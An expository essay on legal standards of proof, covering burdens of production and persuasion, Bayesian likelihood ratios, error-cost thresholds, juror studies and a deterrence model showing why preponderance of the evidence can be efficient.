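# The optimal standard of proof and whether preponderance of the evidence is efficient

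## Who must bring evidence, who must persuade, and how much is enough

A standard of proof is how convincing evidence must be before a court or other decision-maker accepts a disputed claim. In ordinary civil lawsuits in the United States and other common-law countries, the standard is usually preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. American prosecutors must meet a much higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Economists disagree about whether the civil standard is efficient or whether a higher or lower one would leave people better off, given the harm from wrong decisions in both directions and the way people behave when they expect such decisions. The same question arises outside court, because officials also act on incomplete evidence when they license a nuclear power plant, approve a drug, or accept a developer's assertion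 that an AI system is safe.

The preponderance standard settles many disputes, yet the Harvard legal economist Kaplow (2012) observed in *Burden of Proof* that many treatises on evidence and procedure give little or no reason for it. The terminology is also confusing, because lawyers use "burden of proof" for three different things.

### One phrase, three questions

The party with the burden of production must bring evidence forward and loses by default if it brings none. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence, once it is all in, fails to convince. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be.

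Suppose a patient comes out of an operation with a damaged nerve and sues the physician. Careless surgery can cause this injury, but so can bad luck during careful surgery. The best record of what happened is the operating-room log, which the hospital holds. A judge who had seen all the evidence, including the log, would put the chance that the physician was careless at 60 percent.

Suppose the physician must produce the log, the patient bears the burden of persuasion, and the standard is preponderance. If the log leads the judge to put the probability of the patient's claim at 60 percent, she wins. If only the burden of production shifts to the patient, she must supply the evidence of how the operation went. She cannot get the log and has no other evidence on the point, so she loses by default before the judge can reach the 60 percent estimate.

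If the log is back in evidence and only the standard changes, from preponderance to "clear and convincing evidence", which many American judges read as roughly 75 percent, the patient loses after a full hearing because 60 percent is now too low. If the higher standard stays and only the burden of persuasion moves, the physician must show clearly and convincingly that he took care. With the same log and the same 60 percent estimate for the patient's claim, the judge sees only a 40 percent chance that he did, so the physician loses.

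The burden of persuasion matters more as the standard rises. At a 75 percent standard, the outcome depends on which party bears the burden whenever the judge's estimate falls between 25 and 75 percent. Under preponderance, the burden matters only in ties, and an exact tie almost never happens if probabilities can take any value. Kaplow suspects that judges and jurors see a range of close cases as ties, so "more likely than not" may in practice require a probability of about 55 percent when the plaintiff bears the burden.

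John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence, called this burden the risk of nonpersuasion. He explained it with an example from outside the courtroom, which *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reprints. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to stay out. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money, so B can win without saying anything.

A recent malpractice suit shows that a duty to bring evidence can end a case before a court considers its merits. Harold Berk hurt an ankle while visiting Delaware, had serious problems and surgery after treatment, and sued the hospital and one of the doctors. Delaware law requires a malpractice plaintiff to file an affidavit from a medical professional attesting that the suit has merit. Berk filed none with his complaint, so the federal trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court agreed, without either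 weighing the quality of his treatment. On 20 January 2026 the Supreme Court reversed 9–0, as SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy* (2026) records. The federal rules require only a short and plain statement of the claim at the outset, so the Delaware requirement does not apply in federal court. An affidavit due at filing comes earlier than the burden of production proper, but failing to provide it has the same effect. Mann, in *Justices reject state limits on malpractice actions for cases in federal court*, guesses that the ruling will not change malpractice litigation much overall.

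James Bradley Thayer distinguished the burden of production from the burden of persuasion in an 1890 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. The distinction matters because, as Stein (1996) explains in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, a good reason for placing one burden can be a bad reason for placing the other. A party who holds the key document has an advantage only until the court reads it. The hospital's possession of the log is therefore a good reason to make the physician's side produce it, but not to make the physician lose if the judge is still undecided afterwards. Jeremy Bentham had proposed putting the burden of proof on whoever could carry it most easily, which on Thayer's analysis is advice only about production.

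Some scholars disagree. Jody Kraus argued in 1994 that in disputes over whether goods match the contract, the party with better access to the evidence should also bear the burden of persuasion. Stein replies that this would not reveal hidden evidence, because a party with a damning document will suppress it whoever bears the burden: defeat is certain if the party discloses it and only probable otherwise. That seems right for damning documents, but it is less persuasive for a physician's log that might help either side. A physician who loses when the judge is in doubt has more reason to risk disclosing the log than one who wins. Still, a court that wants the log can order someone to produce it without shifting the burden of persuasion.

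### The standards that courts use

American courts use three standards of proof: preponderance of the evidence for most civil cases, clear and convincing evidence for a limited set of civil matters with especially grave consequences, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt for criminal charges. Most courts discourage or prohibit trial judges from putting a number on reasonable doubt. But when C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, in a study Kaplow cites, their answers averaged 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for reasonable doubt. Only about a third of the judges chose 90 percent for reasonable doubt, and most of the others chose 80, 85, 95 or 100.

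References to a preponderance standard began to appear only in the late eighteenth century, after lawyers and judges had started to speak of reasonable doubt, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Leubsdorf on the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* (2014). American judges did not instruct juries about preponderance until the middle of the nineteenth century, and English judges began even later. Leubsdorf (2015), in *The Surprising History of the Preponderance Standard of Civil Proof*, calls the standard's policy foundations questionable.

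Preponderance is the default standard in American civil cases, and the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed this on 15 January 2025 in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc., et al. v. Carrera et al*. EMD distributes food around Washington, D.C. It paid no overtime to sales representatives who managed stock and took orders at grocery stores, arguing that they were "outside salesmen", whom federal law exempts from overtime pay. The employer has to prove the exemption. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, found that EMD fell short, and ordered it to pay. The Fourth Circuit, the only federal appeals court to use the higher standard for these exemptions, affirmed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that EMD had to prove the exemption only by a preponderance of the evidence. It left the appeals court to decide whether EMD had failed to meet even that standard.

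The justices listed three situations in which American civil courts require more than a preponderance. A statute may set a higher standard. The Constitution may require one, as it does before a state commits someone to a psychiatric institution or ends a parent's rights. A higher standard may also apply when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping a person of citizenship. Overtime pay cases fit none of these. The employees had also used the access argument to support a higher standard, saying that employers control much of the evidence. The Court answered that this is also true in discrimination cases, where preponderance applies.

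In Carrera, the Supreme Court of the United States defended the default standard in one sentence, saying that it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". The Court declined to go further into policy, so the case is excellent authority on what the American default is, but not on whether that default is a good one.

In continental Europe, by contrast, civil and criminal cases share a single standard, under which judges must be personally convinced that the facts are true (Engel 2008, *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*). France's code of criminal procedure contains this standard, and French courts also apply it in civil disputes. Germany's code of civil procedure requires the court's personal conviction, and the country's highest civil court held in its *Anastasia* decision that a judge may not settle for an estimate of probabilities, even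 a very high one. The judge may start with doubts but must overcome them. The American scholars Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin called the continental approach "downright bizarre". The Italian scholar Michele Taruffo replied that they had misunderstood it, and that full conviction is not the same as proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A court may have rational grounds for requiring more than a probability just above 50 percent, but the effect is harsh for the patient with the damaged nerve, because a judge who considers the claim 60 percent likely is hardly convinced. Engel points out that a legal system can help such plaintiffs without changing the general standard. It can shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant, let the plaintiff rely on an established regularity until the defendant casts doubt on it, or relax the standard for facts that are unusually hard to prove, as German law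 does for the amount of damage.

Many lawyers on both continents dislike attaching any probability to a standard of proof, but Kaplow argues that a consistent judge implicitly applies a probability cutoff. In a set of cases that differ only in the probability that the defendant did wrong, a judge who finds liability in one case must also find it in every case where the probability is higher. A judge who clears one defendant must likewise clear everyone with a lower probability. Some cutoff must therefore separate the two groups, whether or not the judge could name it. The argument assumes that only probability differs between cases, and a German judge might object that conviction depends on more than that. Still, it is hard to compare standards without this argument.

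### Two errors and the strength of evidence

A court can err by holding liable someone who did no wrong (mistaken liability) or by clearing someone who did (mistaken exoneration). For a given body of evidence, a stricter cutoff for liability makes mistaken liability rarer and mistaken exoneration more common. Kaplow illustrates this with two bell curves, one for the evidence left by harmful acts and one for the evidence left by benign acts. Harmful acts tend to leave stronger evidence, but the curves overlap. In his drawing, a court that set the cutoff where the curves cross would hold liable about 95 percent of the people before it who committed harmful acts and about 5 percent of those who committed benign ones.

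How often a finding of liability is wrong depends on those percentages and on how many harmful and benign acts come to court. If 20 harmful and 100 benign acts come to court, and 95 percent of the harmful acts and 5 percent of the benign ones lead to liability, there are 19 correct findings of liability and 5 mistaken ones, so about a fifth of the defendants found liable did nothing wrong. To avoid confusing those percentages with the share of findings that are wrong, one needs a measure of how strong the evidence is and a rule for turning that strength into a probability.

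The measure is the likelihood ratio. Write H for a harmful act, B for a benign one and e for the evidence, and let P(e | H) be the probability of seeing that evidence if the act was harmful. Then

LR(e) = P(e | H) / P(e | B)

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives the example of evidence that has a probability of 1 in 100 if the act was harmful and 1 in 1,000 if it was benign, a ratio of 10. In the patient's lawsuit, this could be a pattern of nerve damage that follows one careless operation in 100 and one careful operation in 1,000. Only the ratio matters, so the pattern points towards carelessness even though careless surgery rarely produces it. Evidence that turns up in 1 of 5 harmful cases and 4 of 5 benign ones has a ratio of 0.25, so it points towards innocence, even though harmful acts produce it far more often than they produce the nerve pattern.

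A ratio of 10 does not mean that the physician was probably careless. That also depends on the prior probability, or base rate: how common carelessness is among cases of this kind before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

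posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, written out,

P(H | e) / P(B | e) = [P(H) / P(B)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | B)]

The left-hand side gives the posterior odds of the harmful act, which take into account both the base rate and the evidence.

The nerve pattern multiplies the prior odds of carelessness by 10, so a patient with the same injury can win or lose depending on how common careless operations are among suits like this one. If careless and careful operations are equally common, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 10 to 1, or 91 percent, which would satisfy many judges in a criminal trial. If there is one careless operation for every four careful ones, the posterior odds are 10 to 4, or 71 percent, which meets preponderance but just misses clear and convincing evidence. If there is one for every twenty, the posterior odds are 10 to 20, or 33 percent, and the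 patient loses under every standard.

### A minimum strength and a minimum probability

Whether evidence meets the preponderance standard also depends on how many harmful and benign acts come before the court. Kaplow supposes 100 of each, with evidence that appears in 10 percent of the harmful cases and 5 percent of the benign ones. Fifteen cases show the evidence and ten of them are harmful, so the probability of harm is two-thirds. If there are only 20 harmful acts and nothing else changes, seven cases show the evidence and two are harmful. The probability falls to two-sevenths, and the defendant is not liable under preponderance. Now suppose there are 200 harmful acts and 25 benign ones, and the evidence appears in 2 percent of the harmful cases and 8 percent of the benign ones. Four harmful cases and two benign ones show the evidence, so the defendant is liable under preponderance even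 though the evidence, taken by itself, favours the defendant four to one.

A standard that fixes a minimum probability therefore calls for evidence of different strength in different settings. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows how much. The evidence suffices when

LR(e) > m × P(B) / P(H)

where m is the minimum probability divided by one minus that probability. For preponderance m is 1. The table below takes 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for reasonable doubt, and gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed when harmful and benign cases come to court in three different proportions.

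| Standard | Minimum probability | m | Equal numbers | 1 harmful to 5 benign | 8 harmful to 1 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 50% | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.375 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 9 | 9 | 45 | 1.125 |

Even preponderance requires fairly strong evidence when most defendants are innocent, while proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires almost no evidence beyond the base rate when nearly all of them did wrong.

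A court could instead fix the minimum strength of the evidence, which Kaplow calls an "evidence threshold," and let the probability vary. Under an evidence threshold of 5, the nerve pattern, with its ratio of 10, would be enough for liability whether careless surgery was common or rare. Under a minimum probability of 50 percent, it would be enough only if there were more than one careless operation for every ten careful ones.

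Applying a minimum probability also requires choosing a base rate. The relevant group for the patient might be all operations of this type, only those that ended in nerve damage, or only those that led to a lawsuit, and carelessness will be more common in some of these groups than in others. The base rate may also be counted twice. Stein quotes Vaughn Ball's 1961 warning that jurors already have the ordinary run of cases in mind when they start deliberating. If they end up evenly balanced and the court then breaks the tie by asking which side is usually right in such cases, the court uses that information a second time.

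Pennsylvania's model instruction for civil juries, which Engel reproduces, contains both kinds of rule. Jurors hear that the claim must be more likely true than not, which sets a minimum probability. They are also told to picture a balance scale, put each side's evidence in its own pan, and find for the plaintiff if the scale tips even slightly the plaintiff's way. Taken literally, this sets a minimum strength of evidence, a likelihood ratio above 1. The two rules agree when harmful and benign cases are equally common. But if 20 operations were careless and 100 were careful, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would tip the scale towards the patient even though her claim would still probably be false.

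## The error-cost argument for 50 percent

A judge who thinks the patient's claim is 60 percent likely to be true may be wrong whichever side wins. The usual defence of the preponderance standard treats the verdict as a decision under risk, in which the judge works out what each kind of mistake would cost and chooses the verdict with the lower expected cost.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the defendant did wrong. Let C1 be the cost of mistaken liability and C2 the cost of mistaken exoneration. A finding of liability is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Clearing the defendant is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. Liability is the cheaper choice when

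(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If either mistake in the patient's case would cost $100,000, a finding against the physician has an expected cost of $40,000 and a finding for him $60,000, so the patient should win. The threshold is one half whenever the two mistakes cost the same. If mistaken liability cost $200,000 and the other mistake still cost $100,000, the threshold would be two-thirds, and the physician would win on the same evidence.

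The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It should be 75 percent if mistaken liability is three times as bad as mistaken exoneration, and 90 percent if it is nine times as bad. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) calculates that if this means a mistaken conviction is ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The ten to one has to be a ratio of costs, because a court that uses this threshold will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. If prosecutors bring only guilty people to trial, for example, the court will free some of them and convict no innocent people.

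John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and Di that of convicting an innocent one. This threshold is equivalent to C1/(C1 + C2). Kaplan counted only the costs of mistakes, and Laurence Tribe and others objected that correct verdicts can differ in value too. The formula still works if C1 and C2 measure the difference in value between the wrong verdict and the right one in the same case. Suppose both mistakes cost 100, and a correct conviction also brings a benefit of 50 because it takes a dangerous person off the streets. A mistaken acquittal also loses that benefit, so C2 is 150 and the threshold falls to 40 percent.

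### The argument and its premises

For civil cases, the argument that the threshold should be one half has four premises:

1. Mistaken liability and mistaken exoneration cost the same.
2. The standard does not affect which cases reach court.
3. The court uses all the relevant evidence.
4. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible in total.

If these hold, the court should always side with the party that is more likely to be right. Suppose ten cases are like the patient's, each with a 60 percent chance that the patient is right. If the court finds for every patient, it makes four mistakes on average. Under a 75 percent standard, every patient loses and the court makes six mistakes on average.

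The best-known judicial statement of the argument is Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence in *In re Winship* (1970), which cites Kaplan. A New York judge had found that a boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, while admitting that the proof met only the preponderance standard. The Supreme Court held that such a charge requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two possible errors. He thought a mistaken verdict for the defendant in a private suit for money was "no more serious in general" than a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff, but that convicting an innocent person was far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

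Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, agreed. In a passage that Kaplow quotes, Posner wrote that in the typical civil trial there is "no basis for supposing" that mistaken liability costs more on average than mistaken exoneration. A probability even slightly above 50 percent is therefore enough for the plaintiff to win.

### Whether the two mistakes cost the same

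Harlan and Posner assert that the costs are equal but do not measure them. Kaplow notes that other judges and scholars typically say only that civil cases lack the special features of criminal ones. He suspects that 50 percent appeals to lawyers largely because no other number between 0 and 100 stands out. The Supreme Court said in *Addington v. Texas* that society has "a minimal concern" with the outcome of private money disputes, and Kaplow remarks that, if so, one might wonder why civil litigation exists.

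When a dispute is only about money, it is reasonable to guess that a mistaken verdict does equal harm whichever side it favors. If a court wrongly orders a borrower to repay $10,000, the borrower loses $10,000, and if it wrongly refuses, the lender loses the same amount. But nobody has shown that the harms are equal in a malpractice case, where a careful physician wrongly held liable may lose his reputation and an injured patient wrongly denied damages may be unable to pay for care.

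High stakes alone do not justify a higher standard of proof, although lawyers often say they do. If both mistakes become ten times as costly, C1/(C1 + C2) does not change. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where a mistaken acquittal can be very costly too. Günther's threshold does rise with the severity of the sentence, so it is higher for murder than for shoplifting. But he counts only retributive justice and undeserved punishment as costs. He leaves out deterrence and the danger of releasing a criminal, which are the main reasons a mistaken acquittal would be worse for murder than for shoplifting.

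Eyal Zamir and Ilana Ritov suggested a psychological reason why mistakenly imposing liability might be worse than mistakenly denying a claim, even in money disputes. People feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. A defendant who has to pay suffers a loss, while a plaintiff who gets nothing misses a gain. Putting 2.25 and 1 into the formula gives a threshold of about 69 percent. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, rejects the argument because it ignores losses suffered before the lawsuit. A plaintiff whose car the defendant wrecked has already suffered a loss, and there is no good reason to count only the defendant's. The lender in a loan dispute has also lost money before going to court.

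Schweizer also asked Swiss judges and other court lawyers how bad they thought the mistakes were. At a seminar in Bern, he told them to imagine they had a donor's 100,000 francs to spend on preventing any of the four possible outcomes of a loan dispute (two correct verdicts and two mistaken ones). Of the 47 who completed the exercise properly, 34 split all the money equally between preventing the two mistakes. The average answers imply a threshold of 51 percent. So Harlan's intuition is common even among lawyers whose own legal system officially demands much more than a preponderance. But this was a survey of opinion about a simple debt between two people of similar wealth, where it is most plausible that the two mistakes are equally bad.

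### Which cases come to court, and what the court knows

The premise that the standard does not affect which cases reach court is false if people respond to the standard, as Kaplow stresses. Even with a fixed standard, the mix of cases depends on who settles. Allen (2025), in *Larry Laudan, the Pursuit of Truth, and the Meaninglessness of Burdens*, plots trials by the probability of liability that the factfinder assigns, with one curve for trials that defendants deserve to win and another for trials that plaintiffs deserve to win. If the curves are mirror images, a threshold of 50 percent minimizes errors and divides them equally between the two sides. But suppose many blameless defendants settle because defendants dislike risk more than plaintiffs do. In Allen's drawing of that situation, a threshold of about 40 percent produces fewer errors than 50 percent and divides them more equally.

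This result depends on factfinders failing to adjust for which cases settle. Suppose a judge accurately rates 200 cases at 45 percent, so the plaintiff deserves to win 90 of them. Now suppose half of the 110 blameless defendants settle. The plaintiff deserves to win 90 of the remaining 145 cases, or 62 percent. A judge who knew this would raise the estimate to 62 percent, and the right threshold would still be one half. A judge who kept the estimate at 45 percent would do better with a lower threshold. Judges rarely know much about the cases that settled, so Allen has found a real problem, but it is a problem with judges' estimates rather than with the formula.

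Allen goes further and concludes that burdens of persuasion, taken alone, are "largely meaningless", because every ruling on evidence also shifts the curves. That seems too strong, since raising the standard from 50 to 90 percent would make liability rarer for the same cases and evidence, even if nobody can predict how much it would change verdicts in a particular courtroom.

Courts do not use all the relevant evidence either, because some rules exclude it and judges are wary of bare statistics. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) discusses a hypothetical in which a bus forces a driver off the road at night. The driver can say only that the bus was blue, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in town. Courts have generally refused to award damages on evidence like this. If the company's buses cause 80 percent of such accidents, a court that found against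 the company in 100 such suits would make about 20 mistakes, and one that always refused would make about 80. Refusing therefore leads to more mistakes, though courts may have other good reasons to do it.

Ignoring base rates can also help plaintiffs who should lose. In a problem that Cheng takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85 percent of a city's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was blue. Because blue cabs are rare, the probability that the cab was blue is only 41 percent. A court that relied only on the witness's 80 percent accuracy would find against the blue company and usually be wrong. Cheng thinks courts tend to make this mistake because fairness seems to require that both parties start level, with prior odds of 1 to 1.

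### Fewest mistakes and equal shares

In *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), which Kaplow quotes, the Supreme Court justified preponderance on the ground that it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. That aim can conflict with making as few mistakes as possible. If 100 patients bring claims that are each 60 percent likely to be true, all of them win under preponderance, and about 40 of the verdicts are mistakes, all against careful physicians.

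To divide the mistakes equally, a court would have to let 60 of the patients win, chosen at random, and reject the other 40 claims. About 24 careful physicians would then have to pay and about 24 injured patients would wrongly get nothing, for a total of 48 mistakes instead of 40. No court would decide cases by lot, but the example shows that preponderance can minimize mistakes without dividing them equally between the parties. It does both only when the cases fall evenly on either side of 50 percent, as in Allen's mirror-image curves.

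### Claims with more than one element

Plaintiffs usually have to prove several elements, and it is not obvious whether the 50 percent threshold applies to each element or to the claim as a whole. In an example from Allen and Stein's *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, a buyer must prove that a seller agreed to deliver goods and that the seller did not deliver them. Suppose the two elements are independent and each is 70 percent likely. Under the usual understanding of the law, the buyer has proved both elements and wins. Yet the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. With three independent elements at 60 percent each, the claim is 21.6 percent likely to be true. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

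A court that checked elements one at a time would therefore be wrong in about 51 of 100 cases like the buyer's, and in about 78 of 100 cases like the one with three elements. If it instead applied the 50 percent threshold to the whole claim, the plaintiff would need about 71 percent on each of two independent elements. Cheng finds it odd that a defendant could then raise the probability required on one element merely by contesting another. This is less odd on the error-cost view, because a claim with more disputed parts can be false in more ways. The problem is smaller when the elements tend to be true together, but a whole claim can never be more probable than its least probable element.

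Cheng answers that juries compare stories. Suppose a plaintiff says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. The defendant denies speeding and says the injury is older. Suppose also that the plaintiff's two points are independent and each is 70 percent likely. Since each point may be true or false, there are four possible stories.

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 49% |
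| Speeding, but the injury is older | 21% |
| No speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 21% |
| No speeding, and the injury is older | 9% |

Cheng would have the jury compare the plaintiff's story with each of the other stories separately, and the plaintiff wins because that story is more likely than any of them. The plaintiff also wins whenever the elements are independent and each is more than 50 percent likely. If the parties dispute only one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the defendant was speeding, Cheng's rule is the same as a 50 percent threshold.

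This fits what courts tell juries but leads to more mistakes. In 100 cases like the one in the table, the defendant deserves to win about 51, but Cheng's rule gives all 100 to the plaintiff. Cheng derives the rule from the same two error costs as Kaplan, but does not let the defendant combine the three rival stories. He concedes that this is almost certainly not the best rule if the purpose of trials is to maximise social welfare. The outcome also depends on how the law divides a claim into elements. A defendant may combine driving at 37, 38 and 39 miles per hour into "not speeding", because all three belong to one element, but may not combine "not speeding" with "the injury is older".

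Allen and Stein doubt that courts apply a numerical standard. They argue that judges and jurors ask which side's story makes more sense, considering whether it is coherent, how much of the evidence it covers, and whether its causes and effects are believable. Under this approach, which they call relative plausibility, jurors choose the better explanation without multiplying probabilities, so the paradox does not arise. They add that people ordinarily reason this way, and that courts use mathematical probability only in a few well-defined kinds of case.

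This plausibly describes what jurors do. It does not show that the practice is efficient, because the best of several explanations can still be less than 50 percent likely, like the first story in the table. This problem may seldom matter in practice. Kevin Clermont suggests in *Death of Paradox* that factfinders may judge the whole story at once, whatever the instructions say about elements. Judges explain the elements only at the end of the trial, after jurors have heard all the evidence.

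### What judges and jurors do

Around 1970, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges, jurors and students to express preponderance of the evidence on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), the judges' average was 6.1, while 69 jurors from an Illinois county court and 88 sociology students both averaged 7.3. A third of the 1,200 judges surveyed by mail replied. All three averages were well above "more likely than not", and those of the jurors and students were close to what many judges now require for clear and convincing evidence.

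People may describe a standard differently from how they apply it, so Schweizer measured both. He presented a dispute over a loan of 20,000 francs or euros to 160 Swiss judges and judicial clerks and 247 members of the German public. Arnold said he had lent his old friend Graf the money in cash, without a receipt. Graf denied it, but his bank account showed a deposit of that amount on the day of the alleged loan, and a witness said Graf had mentioned the loan. Participants marked on a slider how strongly they believed Arnold's story and said whether they would grant his claim.

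The median Swiss court member said that full conviction, the standard in Swiss law, required a probability of 91 percent, but the court members' decisions suggested a much lower threshold. Across court members and the public, a participant who thought Arnold's story 63 percent likely was as likely to grant his claim as to reject it, and Schweizer found no significant difference between the two groups. Zamir and Ritov had estimated a threshold of 70 percent for Israeli trial lawyers, whose law requires only a preponderance. Schweizer concludes that people may have an intuitive threshold that the official standard hardly affects.

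The 63 percent figure is less precise than it looks. Schweizer left out 24 people whose answers seemed inconsistent, including those who granted the claim while believing it less than 50 percent likely. When they are included, the regression in his appendix implies about 61 percent for court members and 57 percent for the public. He also tested only one set of facts, and the result changed when he reversed the roles so that Graf sued for a declaration that he owed nothing. Participants then had to be about 86 percent sure to be as likely to grant the declaration as to refuse it, although very few granted it and the estimate is rough.

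Still, a threshold of 63 percent would be right only if mistaken liability were about 1.7 times as costly as mistaken exoneration, and the Swiss lawyers at the seminar said the costs were about equal. Perhaps lawyers do not decide cases by weighing error costs, or perhaps they overstate their confidence, so that the true probability of a claim they rate at 63 percent is closer to 50 percent.

A Canadian experiment tested whether mock jurors would follow the standard when told the exact probability that the defendant had caused the damage. The probability given to the 354 participants was 5, 50, 51 or 95 percent, and the sum at stake also varied. Only 58 percent of participants gave the answer the standard requires, little better than chance. Among the 90 who reported using the standard, 96 percent gave that answer. Most of the others wanted more evidence or a different kind, much like the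 courts that refuse to decide the bus case on market share.

The wording of the instruction may be part of the problem. In mock trials in the 1980s, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found that changing the verbal definition of the standard did not affect verdicts. When they stated the standard as 51, 71 or 91 percent instead, mock jurors found for the defendant more often as the percentage rose.

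## Demougin and Fluet: why more likely than not gives the strongest incentive to take care

Surgeons know before they operate that a patient may sue, so the way courts decide such suits affects how much care they take. The error-cost argument leaves out this effect because it considers only how accurately the court judges afterwards what happened. In *Preponderance of Evidence* (2002), the economists Dominique Demougin, of Humboldt University Berlin, and Claude Fluet, of the University of Quebec at Montreal, looked for the standard of proof that makes the most people take care. They showed that it is preponderance, provided that courts also refuse to consider certain kinds of evidence. This condition matters a great deal because it amounts to ignoring how common carelessness is.

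### A surgeon's choice

The simplest version of the model comes from Demougin and Fluet's *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2008). A surgeon chooses between high care, which harms nobody, and low care, which saves the surgeon c in time and effort but leaves the patient worse off by L, say $100,000. Only the surgeon knows c, which varies across surgeons and operations. High care is worth taking whenever c is less than L.

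If courts could see how the surgeon operated, they could make every careless surgeon pay $100,000, and every surgeon whose cost of care was lower than that would take care. But courts have to rely on imperfect evidence, x. Each possible x has a probability p_high(x) if the surgeon took high care and p_low(x) if the surgeon took low care. Suppose there are four possibilities.

| Signal | Evidence | p_high | p_low | p_low − p_high |
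|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse noticed nothing, monitor log is clean | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | Nurse recalls a brief delay | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Nurse noticed nothing, but log shows an ignored alarm | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| 4 | Nurse saw a mistake | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

A liability rule says what share of the damages, d(x), the surgeon must pay for each signal. The share can be anything from 0 to 1, but the court cannot award more than L. A careful surgeon bears the cost c and also expects to pay L × Σ p_high(x) d(x), while a careless one expects to pay L × Σ p_low(x) d(x). The surgeon therefore takes care if

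c ≤ L × Δ, where Δ = Σ [p_low(x) − p_high(x)] × d(x)

Demougin and Fluet call Δ "deterrence". When damages are all or nothing, Δ is the rise in the probability of liability when a surgeon takes low care instead of high care.

Deterrence, Δ, can reach 1 only if the evidence shows with certainty what the surgeon did. When the evidence is imperfect, surgeons whose cost of care c is between ΔL and L skimp, although care would cost less than the harm. No rule can deter too much in this model, so the best rule is the one with the largest Δ.

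### The theorem

Deterrence is largest when the surgeon pays in full wherever p_low(x) is greater than p_high(x) and pays nothing wherever it is smaller.

The proof takes a few lines. Call this rule d\* and compare it with any other rule d. The difference in deterrence is

Σ [p_low(x) − p_high(x)] × [d\*(x) − d(x)]

The second bracket cannot be negative where the first is positive, because d\*(x) is 1 there, and it cannot be positive where the first is negative, because d\*(x) is then 0. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or more, so no other rule deters better. If the two probabilities are equal, who wins does not affect deterrence, and Demougin and Fluet have the plaintiff lose.

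In the example, the surgeon should pay for signals 3 and 4. The table compares that rule with stricter and looser ones.

| Surgeon pays for | Probability of paying if careful | Probability of paying if careless | Deterrence | Takes care if it costs at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 4 only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | $35,000 |
| Signals 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | $50,000 |
| Signals 2, 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | $40,000 |
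| All signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | $0 |

Adding the ignored alarm to the grounds for liability raises all surgeons' expected damages, but it raises them more for careless surgeons than for careful ones. Adding the brief delay raises them more for careful surgeons. If surgeons had to pay damages whatever the evidence, taking care would not reduce what they pay.

Awarding partial damages in proportion to the probability of carelessness would weaken deterrence, although it might seem fairer. Starting from even odds, a court would award about 17, 40, 67 and 89 percent of the loss for the four signals, and deterrence would be only 0.30.

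The court does not need to know the surgeon's cost of care or the size of the harm to apply the rule. Nor does it need to assume, as the error-cost argument does, that mistaken liability and mistaken exoneration are equally bad. Kaplow explains why in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. Both mistakes weaken the surgeon's incentive to take care, because mistaken exoneration makes carelessness more attractive and mistaken liability makes care less attractive. A one-point increase in the percentage of either mistake weakens the incentive by the same amount. Deterrence therefore equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, as Fluet (2020) notes in *L'économie de la preuve judiciaire*. Under the best rule in the example, 20 percent of careful surgeons pay and 30 percent of careless ones escape liability, so deterrence is 0.50.

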